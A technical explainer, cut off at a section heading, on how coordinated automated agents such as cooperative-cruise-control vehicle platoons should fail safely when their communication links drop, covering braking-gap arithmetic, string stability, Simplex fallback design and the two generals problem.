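# How tightly coordinated AI agents should fail when they lose their communication link

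## When safety depends on a communication link

In a tightly coordinated group of automated agents, members exchange messages continuously and rely on them to stay safe. The agents may be cars a few metres apart on a motorway, drones in shared airspace, trading programs that set prices from one another's quotes, or language-model agents that pass work down a chain. Losing contact makes a member of an ordinary team slower or less useful, but in a tightly coordinated group it can cause an accident, because the members were already working closer together, faster or with fewer checks than any of them could safely manage alone.

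Road vehicles are the clearest example because almost everything that matters can be measured in metres and seconds. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows the vehicle ahead using only onboard sensors. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses radio messages about what the vehicle ahead is about to do. A line of vehicles driving this way is called a platoon, and engineers usually state its spacing as a time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) tested five cars with ACC on a Swedish proving ground and found that the shortest setting kept them a little over 1 s apart, or about 25 m at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Radio allows much shorter gaps. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) report that the smallest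 time gap they know of from tests with a mixed set of real vehicles is 0.3 s, or 7.5 m at the same speed. Short gaps fit more vehicles on the road, and they save fuel because each follower drives in the slipstream of the vehicle ahead.

### Two cars at 25 m/s

Suppose two cars travel at 25 m/s with 7.5 m between them, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower can brake just as hard but starts after a delay. Once its brakes act, each car needs the same distance to stop, 25² / (2 × 8), or about 39 m. The gap therefore shrinks by the distance the follower covers at full speed before it brakes, which is its speed multiplied by the delay.

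A follower that receives a radio warning and brakes within 0.1 s uses up 2.5 m of the 7.5 m gap and stops with 5 m to spare. A follower that relies on its own sensors and takes 1.0 s to brake would need a gap of 25 m. During that second the gap shrinks by 4 m, to 3.5 m, and the follower ends up 8 m/s faster than the leader. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the speed difference persists and the remaining gap closes in 0.44 s. The cars collide about 1.4 s after the leader began to brake.

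| Follower's delay | Distance used up | Outcome with a 7.5 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.5 m | Stops with 5 m to spare |
| 0.2 s | 5 m | Stops with 2.5 m to spare |
| 0.3 s | 7.5 m | Stops with nothing to spare |
| 1.0 s | 25 m | Collides after 1.4 s, 8 m/s faster than the leader |
| 1.7 s | 42.5 m | Collides after 1.4 s, before it has begun to brake |

Massera, Terra and Wolf (2016), in *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic*, reached much the same figure for cars with equal brakes. At 25 m/s, with a total delay of 0.27 s for communication, processing and braking, they calculated a minimum safe distance of about 7 m. They also calculated that a 2 m gap at that speed would require a total delay of 80 ms, but the brakes alone can take 100 ms to reach full pressure.

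Both delays in the example are plausible, though the one for onboard sensors is short. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) reports road tests in which two full-size cars sent 25 messages a second with an average latency of 20 ms, and the car's own actuators added 0.15 s. That total of 0.17 s would use up 4.25 m, well within the gap. For ACC, Makridis and colleagues measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 s, and *openACC* (2020), a public database of car-following experiments, lists minimum estimates of 1.6 to 2.6 s for eleven systems. A car that took 1.6 s would hit the leader before its brakes came on, but the ACC figures come from ordinary driving, and a dedicated emergency-braking function may well react sooner.

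The radio case also has weaknesses. If the follower can brake at only 7 m/s² against the leader's 8, it needs another 5.6 m to stop. Even with a delay of 0.1 s, the total is then 8.1 m, more than the 7.5 m available. Full braking in response to a message alone is also some way from normal use. According to *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), current standards for vehicle communication do not meet the functional-safety requirements for it.

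If the radio fails while the leader holds a steady speed, these two cars can drive on for minutes without colliding, but they are unprotected if the leader brakes. The time margin (how long a group stays safe after coordination ends if nobody changes behaviour) must therefore be calculated for the worst case, in which the link fails just as the leader brakes. The cars would then collide after 1.4 s, but the follower can prevent this only if it starts braking within 0.3 s, so the usable margin is 0.3 s.

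A sender can use the same kind of calculation. *CIPS* (2026), a paper on how long networked machines can safely go without an update, models a platoon in which the gap must stay above 3 m and can close at up to 8.5 m/s, and a new message takes 0.10 s to arrive. A gap of 7.5 m could shrink to 3 m in 0.53 s, so the next message has to leave within 0.43 s.

### How links fail and how peers fail

Link loss means that messages between agents stop or arrive too late to act on. Sharma, Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *CADET*, simulated a vehicle following a leader that brakes suddenly. When the follower received a braking message directly by radio, it never collided, even at the longest delays tested. When it instead sent camera images to a remote data centre for analysis, it collided once network delay reached the worst tenth of its range. The experiment shows that delay can be dangerous, but it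 did not include a follower with onboard image analysis, so it doesn't show that radio is safer than onboard sensors. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) describes attackers who cause delay deliberately by flooding a network with traffic until genuine messages stall.

Packet loss occurs when individual messages fail to arrive although the link still works. Some packet loss is normal. ETSI's *Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, specifies 30 messages a second for the most automated platoons, with 99.99 per cent delivered on time. A link that just meets this target loses or delays one message about every five and a half minutes. For the least automated platoons the target is 90 per cent, which allows three lost or late messages a second.

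A controller can tolerate a single missing message but may not tolerate a long run of them. Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulated ten vehicles at 30 m/s that lost seven of every eight messages while the leader braked hard. Some controller settings led to collisions even though they met a condition for string stability, the property that a disturbance does not grow as it passes back along the line of vehicles.

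A partition splits a group into parts whose agents can communicate with each other but not with agents in other parts. If the front five cars of a platoon lose contact with the rear five, each half still has a working network and may carry on as though it were the whole group. In a total loss, no agent receives anything from any other.

Real cases are often hard to classify. In *First Observations about Response Times and Connectivity in a Vehicles Platooning Experiment*, Lanaud, Ladino and Buisson (2021) analysed test-track runs of five cars using cooperative adaptive cruise control. The first follower responded to the leader much faster than cars using ordinary adaptive cruise control did, but the fourth follower did not. They suspect lost connectivity was the reason, but their sample included only nine speed changes.

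An agent can also fail while its link still works. It may stop, and its neighbours, receiving nothing, cannot easily tell whether the agent or the link has failed. It may repeat old data, and a position report that is one second old misplaces a car travelling at 25 m/s by 25 m. Or it may send wrong data. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) lists the broadcast of corrupted flight paths among the failures that could make drones collide. An agent that sends wrong or inconsistent messages, through a fault or on purpose, is a misbehaving peer, known in distributed computing as a Byzantine one.

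A receiver can detect missing messages by counting the seconds since the last one, but wrong data may give no sign that anything has failed. A silent failure produces no error signal when it happens and shows only in the final result. If one software agent in a chain passes on a plausible but false figure, the finished work will be wrong even if every later agent does its own part correctly.

### What an agent can fall back to

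A fallback is the behaviour an agent switches to when it can no longer coordinate. Five fallbacks are common, and systems often combine them.

The simplest response to a lost link is to stop. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip enters a stable state called the minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. A trading program can withdraw its quotes, and a software agent can leave a task unfinished. Stopping suits agents that are safe at rest. It does not suit a drone in the air, and it hardly suits a car in the fast lane.

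An agent can instead keep using the last plan it received. This requires nothing extra and bridges a short gap in messages, but the plan becomes outdated as the gap continues. It stays useful longer if the peers sent their intended paths as well as their current position and speed. This is the idea behind intention sharing, which *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* studies.

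A CACC car that continues on its own sensors becomes an ACC car, which reacts more slowly. The change is safe only if the gap is long enough for that slower reaction, and sometimes even a long gap is not enough. Sabry, Del Re and colleagues (2025), in *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios*, simulated a fallback that uses only a laser range sensor and the follower's own speed. When the leader braked at 6 m/s², the follower stopped in time from 30, 50 and 70 km/h. At 90 km/h, the speed in the worked example, it hit the leader, although the published settings imply a target gap of about 41 m. A controller that uses more information should do better.

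For this reason, agents that fall back to their own sensors usually widen their margins too, but widening takes time. To go from a gap of 7.5 m to the 25 m typical of ACC, the follower has to drop back 17.5 m. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the leader, that takes almost nine seconds, and for most of that time it would still hit the leader if the leader braked hard.

The remaining option is to hand over to a human. Lanaud and colleagues cite an average reaction time of about 1.2 s for human drivers, which is four times the usable margin in the example. A person who was not watching the road will need longer. Handover can work when the margin is minutes long, as it may be for a software agent whose task is not urgent.

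Graceful degradation arranges such fallbacks in order, so that the agent steps down through planned, less capable modes that each remain safe, instead of failing all at once. Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues (2019), in *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons*, designed such a sequence for automated cars. A car in full platoon mode receives messages from both the platoon leader and the car directly ahead. If it loses contact with the leader, it drops to CACC with the car ahead and sends that car a request to relay the leader's messages. If it loses contact with both, it drops to ACC. When no acceptable mode remains, it pulls over as far to the right as possible, stops and warns other road users. An earlier design they built on ended in manual driving, but they assume that no driver is ready to take over.

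With each step down, a car has poorer information and keeps a longer gap. Zarrouki and colleagues set the safe gap as a fixed standstill distance plus reaction time multiplied by speed, and they add a constant to the reaction time for every failure.

The drone design by Giacomossi and colleagues assigns each fault its own response. A drone that misses the swarm's regular "heartbeat" signal for too long returns to base, one with poor satellite positioning lands, and one with a failing motor must fly more slowly. Healthy neighbours take over the affected drone's tasks. The design exists only on paper and has not been flight-tested.

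### Three questions for any fallback

An agent has to detect that the link is lost before it can switch to its fallback, and detection takes up part of the time available. Suppose messages arrive every 0.1 s and a car treats the link as lost after three in a row are missing. In the two-car example, this wait alone uses up the 0.3 s available. A shorter wait would trigger the fallback whenever one or two messages went missing. Zarrouki and colleagues assume a reliable and sufficiently fast fault detector and acknowledge that building one is not trivial, so their simulations test the order of the steps but leave open whether there is time to switch.

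Some agents may not know that they must switch to the fallback, because a radio can fail in one direction only. If the leader can receive but not send, it keeps getting normal messages from its follower and has no sign that its own braking warnings are not getting through. The result is mode disagreement, in which some agents have switched to the fallback and others still act as if coordinated. An agent cannot reliably announce its change of mode, because the announcement needs the link that has just failed.

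A fallback that is safe for one agent may be unsafe when the whole group uses it at once. Designers tend to plan for one agent losing its link while its neighbours still work, but a jammed frequency or a failed server affects every agent. Suppose ten cars all lose their radio and begin to widen their gaps from 7.5 m to 25 m. If each drives 2 m/s slower than the car in front, the tenth has to slow to 7 m/s while the leader drives at 25 m/s. If they open the nine gaps one after another instead, the last pair waits more than a minute for its turn. When a drone swarm loses its shared heartbeat signal, all the drones return to the same base at once, without the messages that kept their paths apart. One trading program that withdraws its quotes does little harm, but if all of them withdraw, nobody is left to trade with. Even stopping can fail when a whole fleet does it, as in the robotaxi stoppage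 in Wuhan.

No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Proofs establish what a design will always do, or what no design can do, under stated assumptions. Tests and fault-injection experiments, in which researchers deliberately break a link or corrupt a message, show how particular systems behave under failures chosen in advance. Incident reports record unplanned failures, but usually without a comparison case. Rules show what operators have to do when a link fails, but they don't prove that the required response works.

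## Theory of vehicle strings: the spacing each kind of control needs

With two cars, safety depends on how soon the follower brakes. In a longer platoon, it also requires that disturbances not grow from car to car. This condition is called string stability, and control theorists use it to work out how much spacing each kind of control needs.

### String stability as a formula

Number the leader 0 and the followers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let aᵢ be the acceleration of car i. Suppose car i − 1 speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm with angular frequency ω, in radians per second. If the cars behave linearly (twice the input produces twice the response), car i settles into the same rhythm, but its swings are larger or smaller by a factor that depends on ω. The transfer function contains this factor for every frequency:

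Γ(s) = Aᵢ(s) / Aᵢ₋₁(s)

Here Aᵢ(s) is the Laplace transform of aᵢ, which rewrites a signal that varies over time as a function of a complex variable s. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, picks out the rhythm with frequency ω, and the magnitude |Γ(jω)| is the factor by which the swings grow or shrink. The platoon is string stable if

sup |Γ(jω)| ≤ 1,

where "sup" means the largest value over all frequencies. If the peak is 1.21, swings at the worst frequency grow by 21 per cent with each car and are 4.6 times as large eight cars further back. If the peak is at most 1, no rhythm grows at all.

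### Why a constant distance needs radio

A platoon is never string stable if every car holds a fixed distance, say 5 m, using only its own radar, whichever linear controller the cars use. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) proved this in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*.

The physical reason is that a follower always reacts a little late. When the car ahead slows down, the gap shrinks before the follower has matched the new speed. To restore the gap, the follower must drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while, so it slows by more than that car did, and the next follower has to slow by more still.

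The proof makes this precise. A car turns acceleration into speed and speed into position, which gives the model two integrators. For very slow disturbances the follower then copies the car ahead exactly, so |Γ| = 1 at zero frequency. For very fast ones the car is too sluggish to respond, so |Γ| is below 1. A theorem from general control theory adds that, for any stable system of this kind,

∫ ln|Γ(jω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0, taken over all frequencies from 0 upwards.

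The logarithm is negative wherever the car damps a disturbance and positive wherever it amplifies one. Since it is negative at high frequencies, it has to be positive somewhere else. Better tuning can move the amplification to another frequency or spread it out, but cannot remove it.

In Seiler and colleagues' example, the peak was 1.21, for oscillations with a period of about seven seconds. They also simulated six cars 5 m apart whose leader accelerated from rest to 20 m/s. The cars furthest from the leader had the largest spacing errors.

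One solution is to send each car the leader's position by radio. If the car gives that position the same weight as the distance to the car ahead, the peak in the same example falls to 0.605. If followers used only the leader's data, errors would not spread, but each follower would ignore a disturbance to the car directly in front of it. Without radio, a car can still use onboard sensors to track the cars ahead and behind, but Seiler and colleagues showed that a controller giving the two equal weight becomes more sensitive to disturbances as the platoon grows.

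The other solution is to let the distance increase with speed, which works without radio. A time gap can restore string stability where a constant distance cannot (Klinge and Middleton, 2009). A follower that has moved closer while slowing down is already near the right distance for its new speed, so it has less distance to recover. The time gap required depends on what information the follower has about the car ahead.

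### What the radio message is worth

Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues (2015), in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, calculated this for one controller with and without its radio link, and also tried the design on three cars. The desired distance follows the rule

desired distance = r + h × v,

where r is a fixed distance at standstill, h the time gap and v the follower's speed. The spacing error eᵢ is the actual distance minus the desired one. The controller computes an intended acceleration uᵢ, which is the command to the engine and brakes, from

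h × (rate of change of uᵢ) = −uᵢ + k₁eᵢ + k₂ × (rate of change of eᵢ) + uᵢ₋₁.

The terms with k₁ and k₂ correct the distance using radar. The last term, uᵢ₋₁, is the intended acceleration of the car ahead, which the follower receives by radio before that car has carried it out. In the model, the message takes only 0.02 s, whereas a command takes 0.2 s to have any effect and the engine or brakes then respond with a lag of 0.1 s.

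If the message arrived instantly, the transfer function would reduce to Γ(s) = 1 / (hs + 1), whose magnitude is below 1 at every frequency above zero, however short the time gap. With the delay of 0.02 s, the shortest string-stable time gap is 0.25 s. The two cars 7.5 m apart at 25 m/s have a time gap of 0.3 s, just above this limit.

When messages stop, the simplest fallback is to drop the last term, which turns the controller into ACC. Ploeg and colleagues instead keep the term and estimate its value. Radar measures distance and relative speed but not acceleration, so they estimate it with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts a quantity from a model and corrects the prediction with each noisy measurement. They call this degraded CACC.

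| Mode | What the follower knows about the acceleration ahead | Shortest string-stable time gap | Distance at 25 m/s, without r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACC | Intended acceleration, by radio | 0.25 s | 6 m |
| Degraded CACC | Estimate from radar | 1.23 s | 31 m |
| ACC | Nothing beyond distance and relative speed | 3.16 s | 79 m |

Relying on the estimate adds almost a second to the required time gap because the estimate comes late. Radar can measure only what the car ahead is already doing, so the follower loses its head start of about 0.3 s. The filter then needs several measurements to tell real braking from noise. Until the estimate catches up, the follower drives too fast and gets too close, so it has to brake harder later to restore the distance. A longer time gap h offsets this by smoothing the follower's response, since the factor 1 / (hs + 1) shrinks as h grows.

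A link can also become slow without failing. The time gap that CACC needs rises with the message delay. The formula gives a gap of about 0.7 s for a delay of 0.15 s. At a delay of 0.44 s, CACC needs a gap of 1.23 s, the same as the degraded mode. Above that delay, the radar estimate is the better choice even though messages still arrive.

The 3.16 s time gap for ACC depends heavily on tuning. Abou Harfouch, Yuan and Baldi (2017), in *An Adaptive Switched Control Approach to Heterogeneous Platooning with Inter-Vehicle Communication Losses*, derive a string-stability condition for the same type of controller, which requires a time gap of at least √(2/k₁) for slow disturbances. With k₁ = 0.2, meaning the car corrects each metre of error with 0.2 m/s² of acceleration, the minimum is 3.16 s. The paper's own ACC mode uses k₁ = 2.5, which lowers the minimum to 0.9 s, and runs at 1 s. The car then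 responds more than twelve times as strongly to each metre of error, including errors in the radar reading. For a different control law, *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimum time gap for ACC of twice the car's actuation lag, or 0.4 to 1 s for passenger cars.

### Opening the gap after the link fails

All these minimum gaps assume that the platoon already has the right spacing, but a platoon that loses its link does not. *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability* (Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the fallback of Ploeg and colleagues keeps the time gap unchanged. At a gap chosen for CACC, the degraded mode dampens disturbances better than ACC but is not string stable.

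At 25 m/s, increasing the time gap from 0.3 s to 1.23 s adds about 23 m between cars. A follower driving 2 m/s slower than the car ahead takes about 12 s to open that distance. If nine followers do this at once, the last must drive 18 m/s slower than the leader, as in the earlier ten-car example. However quickly the gaps open, the last car has to fall back nine times 23 m, or about 210 m, relative to the leader. If this were spread over a minute, the last car would drive only 3.5 m/s slower than the leader, but every pair of cars would spend longer too close together. For the ACC gap of 3.16 s, the last car would have to fall back more than 640 m.

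So a fallback mode can be stable, but switching to it can still be dangerous. Tsao and Hall (1997), in *Safety and Efficiency Tradeoff Analysis for Automated Highway System*, derived formulas for the speed at which the follower hits the leader. These show that the danger does not shrink steadily as the gap opens. The table applies the formulas to cars at 25 m/s, with a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² and a follower that takes 1.0 s to brake.

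| Gap when the leader brakes | Impact speed if the follower also brakes at 8 m/s² | Impact speed if the follower brakes at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 5.7 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| 4 m | 8.0 m/s | 8.0 m/s |
| 7.5 m | 8.0 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
| 15 m | 8.0 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 23 m | 5.7 m/s | 10.1 m/s |
| 25 m | No collision | 8.8 m/s |
| 31 m | No collision | No collision |

At gaps below 4 m, the follower hits the leader before its own brakes act, and a wider gap makes the impact harder because the leader has more time to slow down first. If both cars brake equally hard, the speed difference at impact then stays at 8 m/s for gaps up to 21 m. At wider gaps, the leader stops before the impact, and the follower slows further over the remaining distance. If the follower's brakes are weaker, the speed difference keeps growing while both cars slow, so the impact speed rises until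 the gap is about 23 m.

The table assumes equal speeds, but a follower that is opening its gap is driving more slowly than the vehicle ahead, so it needs a smaller gap. At 23 m/s with equal brakes, it needs 17 m instead of 25 m, which it reaches from 7.5 m in about 5 s. With the weaker brakes, widening the gap from 7.5 m to 17 m still raises the impact speed from 6.9 m/s to 8.1 m/s, and the follower is safe only once the gap reaches 22 m, about 7 s into the manoeuvre.

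### The argument for very small gaps

This curve led early designers of automated highways to conclude that cars should travel either very close together or very far apart, which Shladover proposed in the late 1970s, according to Tsao and Hall. Cars that are very far apart don't collide, while cars that are very close together may collide, but before much speed difference has built up. At spacings in between, collisions are both possible and severe.

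Godbole and Lygeros (2000), in *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems*, tested this for platoons with 1 to 5 m between cars. They simulated uncoordinated emergency braking by cars with randomly varying braking ability, and tracked every collision until all the cars had stopped. Most impacts were below their safety threshold of 3 m/s in platoons of two or three cars, but a substantial share exceeded it in platoons of five or seven. Average severity also rose with the spacing, as the argument predicts. The results therefore supported the argument for short platoons, but designers had platoons of up to 20 cars in mind.

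Godbole and Lygeros found that most of the road capacity longer platoons were meant to add disappeared once the gaps between platoons were large enough to stop a pile-up in one from spreading to the next. Individual cars could then achieve a similar flow without colliding.

Tsao and Hall also objected that nobody knew what would happen after the first gentle bump, which might send a car into the next lane or knock out its sensors. In many of their cases, a vehicle failure led to far more initial collisions in a platoon than among cars travelling separately, so the platoon could be less safe even if only a small fraction of the bumps turned into serious accidents. Godbole and Lygeros left this possibility out because they assumed perfect steering even during collisions.

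The argument also holds only if followers react quickly. Tsao and Hall assumed a total delay of 0.1 s for communication and braking. With that delay and equal brakes, the speed difference can never exceed 0.8 m/s. With a delay of 1.0 s, only gaps below about 0.6 m keep the impact speed under 3 m/s. A platoon that can react within 0.1 s only by using its radio link therefore loses the protection of a small gap when the link fails.

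### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture is a general method in software engineering for combining a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, summarises the aim as keeping the simple controller's safety while gaining the capable one's features. A decision module lets the capable controller run as long as the simple one could still take over safely, and switches to the simple one before that stops being true.

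*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits, and recoverable if the backup controller, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states forever. Some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, when two cars are 7.5 m apart, a slow backup may already be unable to prevent a collision. Because the decision module checks the state only at intervals, designers usually shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one interval, and have the system switch to the backup as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for safe robots, uses a related rule in which the backup takes over once the system could leave the safe region within two checking intervals.

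If the two cars' backup is an ACC system that takes 1.0 s to brake, the recoverable states at 25 m/s are those with a gap of at least 25 m. The platoon's 7.5 m gap was always too short, so even instant detection of the lost link would not make the fallback safe. A backup that could brake within 0.2 s would need only 5 m, leaving a margin of 2.5 m. If the leader braked, that margin would be used up in 0.1 s, so under the *SOTER* rule the decision module would have to check at least once every 0.05 s.

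Simplex therefore requires designers to choose the normal spacing with the backup in mind. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and its secondary controller uses the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. A platoon that followed this principle would need wider spacing or a much faster backup.

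The recoverable region is usually harder to calculate than it is for two cars with known brakes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews several ways to decide when to switch and concludes that all of them depend on how well the designer can describe this region. Some designs approximate it with formulas in advance. Others check each proposed sequence of commands while the system runs, and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

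### Designs that allow for switching and lost messages

Switching between two modes can cause instability even when each mode is stable on its own. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) states this as a general property of switched systems. After a switch, the new mode can respond badly to the errors left by the old one. If the cars switch again before those errors die away, the errors can build up.

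Abou Harfouch and colleagues deal with this by limiting how often the platoon may switch. Their cars use CACC with a time gap of 0.7 s and change to ACC with a gap of 1 s when the link fails. The proof uses a single measure of total error, which shrinks while a mode is active but may jump at each switch, so each mode must last long enough on average for the decrease to outweigh the jump. In their example, CACC has to last more than 8.01 s on average and ACC more than 0.66 s. CACC must last much longer because the proof allows the error measure to grow up to about 120-fold each time the platoon returns to CACC.

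They simulated a leader and five followers with different engines for 120 s. Each link was down for 1.2 s in total, matching a measured packet error rate of about 1 per cent, and the platoon remained string stable. The guarantee keeps the cars' deviation from an ideal platoon within a bound, but that bound doesn't shrink to zero and isn't necessarily smaller than the gap between cars. The guarantee no longer holds if the link drops more often than the limits allow. At 25 m/s, increasing the time gap from 0.7 s to 1 s also means moving the cars 7.5 m further apart, which takes much longer than an outage of about 0.7 s.

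Liu, Baldi and Hirche, in *Collision Avoidance in Longitudinal Platooning*, remove both the limit on switching and the need to open the gap. Their controller uses the same time gap and radar settings in both modes, and CACC only adds a term for the acceleration of the car ahead. They prove that the platoon is string stable in either mode and that each car remains stable however often it switches. They also prove that the cars do not collide, using a property called external positivity, which means that the distance to the car ahead never becomes negative if that car never reverses. In theory, this holds for any time gap above zero, even under ACC. Liu and colleagues attribute earlier findings of unstable ACC at short gaps to control laws with fewer adjustable settings.

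The design is hard to implement at short time gaps because the car's response to a spacing error must grow with the inverse cube of the gap. For a car with an engine lag of 0.1 s, each metre of error requires 0.4 m/s² at a gap of 1 s, the value used in the paper's simulations, but about 15 m/s² at 0.3 s. A radar error of 0.3 m, the largest that Alsuhaim and colleagues allow in their simulations, would then trigger braking or acceleration of more than 4 m/s². The car must also use radar alone to reproduce the braking of the car ahead, with an average lag equal to the time gap. A lag of 0.3 s is five times faster than the quickest commercial ACC systems in the *openACC* database, although those figures come from ordinary driving. The proof leaves out sensor noise and braking limits, so it shows that the logic of ACC does not force a platoon to open its gaps, provided that the sensors and brakes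 are good enough.

A platoon that loses only some of its messages may not have to switch at all. Vegamoor and colleagues give the shortest string-stable time gap as

h = 2τ / (1 + γK),

where τ is the longest actuation lag of any car in the platoon, γ the share of messages that arrive, and K the weight the controller gives to the acceleration received by radio. If no messages arrive, γ is 0 and the formula gives the ACC value of 2τ. With τ = 0.5 s and K = 0.4, the minimum is 0.71 s when every message arrives, 0.86 s when 40 per cent arrive, and 1 s for ACC. In their simulation of six cars with losses in bursts, the leader braked from 25 to 16 m/s. Spacing errors grew along the platoon at a time gap of 0.75 s and shrank at 0.9 s. They conclude that a platoon with a poor link can stay in CACC if it widens its gaps enough.

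However, the formula uses an average, and a single long burst of losses can be much worse than the average. The proof also assumes that losses at successive moments are independent, which is false within a burst, so the simulation is better evidence for bursts. Alsuhaim and colleagues instead base the time gap on the length of the bursts, and in their simulations the platoon stayed string stable while it adjusted its gaps. Their cars keep using the last acceleration they received until 300 ms have passed without a new message, then switch to an estimate from onboard sensors. In the two-car example, 300 ms is the whole usable margin.

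### String stability is not freedom from collision

String stability limits each car's error relative to that of the car ahead. It does not limit the first follower's error, so a platoon can crash at its first gap even if every later car damps the disturbance. The condition also limits a disturbance's total energy, whereas a collision depends on its peak. Vegamoor and colleagues proved that in a string-stable platoon the largest spacing error stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of cars. That is useful for long platoons, but the cars are safe only if the bound is smaller than the gap.

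The formulas also assume that every car can brake as hard as its controller commands. Vegamoor and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by simulating six cars at 30 m/s with a time gap of 1 s, enough for string stability under both ACC and CACC if the cars were identical. They drew each car's maximum braking at random from a published distribution and had the leader brake as hard as it could. In 10,000 runs of each mode, collisions occurred in both, though less often under CACC, for which they assumed a perfect radio link.

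Packet loss can have the same effect. In simulations by Chen and Cetinkaya, cars collided under packet loss even though their settings were string-stable. They therefore check the smallest actual distance between the cars, using a method that also bounds the simulation's numerical error. Such a check can show that a particular sequence of lost messages is safe for a particular braking manoeuvre, but someone has to choose the sequence first.

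## Theory of message loss: what agents can and cannot decide

Control theory gives the spacing each mode needs, but the cars in a platoon also have to end up in the same mode after the link fails. Research in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and communicate by messages, has shown which kinds of agreement are still possible.

### The two generals problem

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley held by the enemy. If both attack at the same time they win, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured, and neither will attack if he hears nothing. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no exchange of messages makes a joint attack certain.

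Suppose some protocol works, and take the case in which both generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. That number cannot be zero, so there is a last message. Its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if the messenger were captured. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the receiver must then attack too, even without the message. Both generals would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the original number was the fewest. Acknowledgements don't help, because the same argument applies to the last acknowledgement.

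A protocol that never lets one general attack alone therefore never lets either general attack, even if every messenger gets through. Halpern and Moses also show that no protocol can guarantee the weaker result that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too.

For a platoon, "attack" corresponds to driving at the short CACC gap. A car that hears nothing should end up in the fallback, just as a general who hears nothing stays in camp. If the cars must never be in different modes, they can therefore never use the short gap. Making the short gap the default does not help, because the cars could then never be sure of leaving it together.

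Designers of any platoon that uses the short gap must therefore accept that its cars may sometimes be in different modes, and must make every mixture of switched and unswitched cars safe. If a car's safety depends only on its own mode and that of the car ahead, they have four combinations to check for each pair, but if it depends on the modes of all the cars in a ten-car platoon, they have 1,024.

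*Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (2023) takes this approach to braking. Each car starts by assuming the worst case for how hard the car ahead can brake. Cars can agree on gentler limits by radio, but a car that needs its follower's confirmation treats a missing reply as no confirmation. A lost message then reduces performance somewhat, but the cars don't rely on a limit that only one of them has accepted.

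The proof leaves some weaker forms of coordination open:

- **Acting at a time set in advance.** Cars with a shared clock can agree beforehand to widen their gaps at five o'clock, and they need no further message to do it. A link failure, however, does not come at an agreed time.
- **Acting almost together.** If every message is certain to arrive, but the delay varies by up to 0.05 s, agents can guarantee to act within 0.05 s of each other. Link loss removes the certainty that messages arrive.
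- **Acting together with high probability.** If 10 per cent of messages go missing independently, three copies of a warning all fail only once in a thousand times. Bursts of losses or a jammer can make all three fail together.

### Limiting how long agents disagree

Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2014), in *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures*, accept that cars will sometimes disagree and limit how long this lasts. Their cars use a shared clock, such as GPS time, to divide time into rounds, and in each round every car sends a message to all the others. A car that misses even one message uses ACC in the next round and sends a default value instead of its usual data. Every other car then either receives the default value or misses that car's message, and switches to ACC in both cases, so the disagreement lasts at most one round.

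This solves the problem of a leader whose radio can receive but not send. The follower misses a message in round 1 and uses ACC in round 2. By round 3 the leader has received either the default value or nothing, so it uses ACC too. With 0.1 s rounds, the switch to ACC takes 0.2 s from the start of round 1, out of the 0.3 s usable margin in the two-car example.

The guarantee requires that a message either arrives within a known time or does not arrive at all. Morales-Ponce and colleagues suggest a limit of 100 ms or less. The guarantee also makes the whole platoon sensitive to a single lost message. In a platoon of ten, 90 messages have to arrive in every round. If 1 per cent are lost independently, only 40 per cent of rounds are complete. If the cars send each message twice, about 99 per cent are complete, but at ten rounds a second the platoon still falls back about every 11 s. Longer rounds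 leave time for more repeats but let a disagreement last longer.

### A silent peer may only be slow

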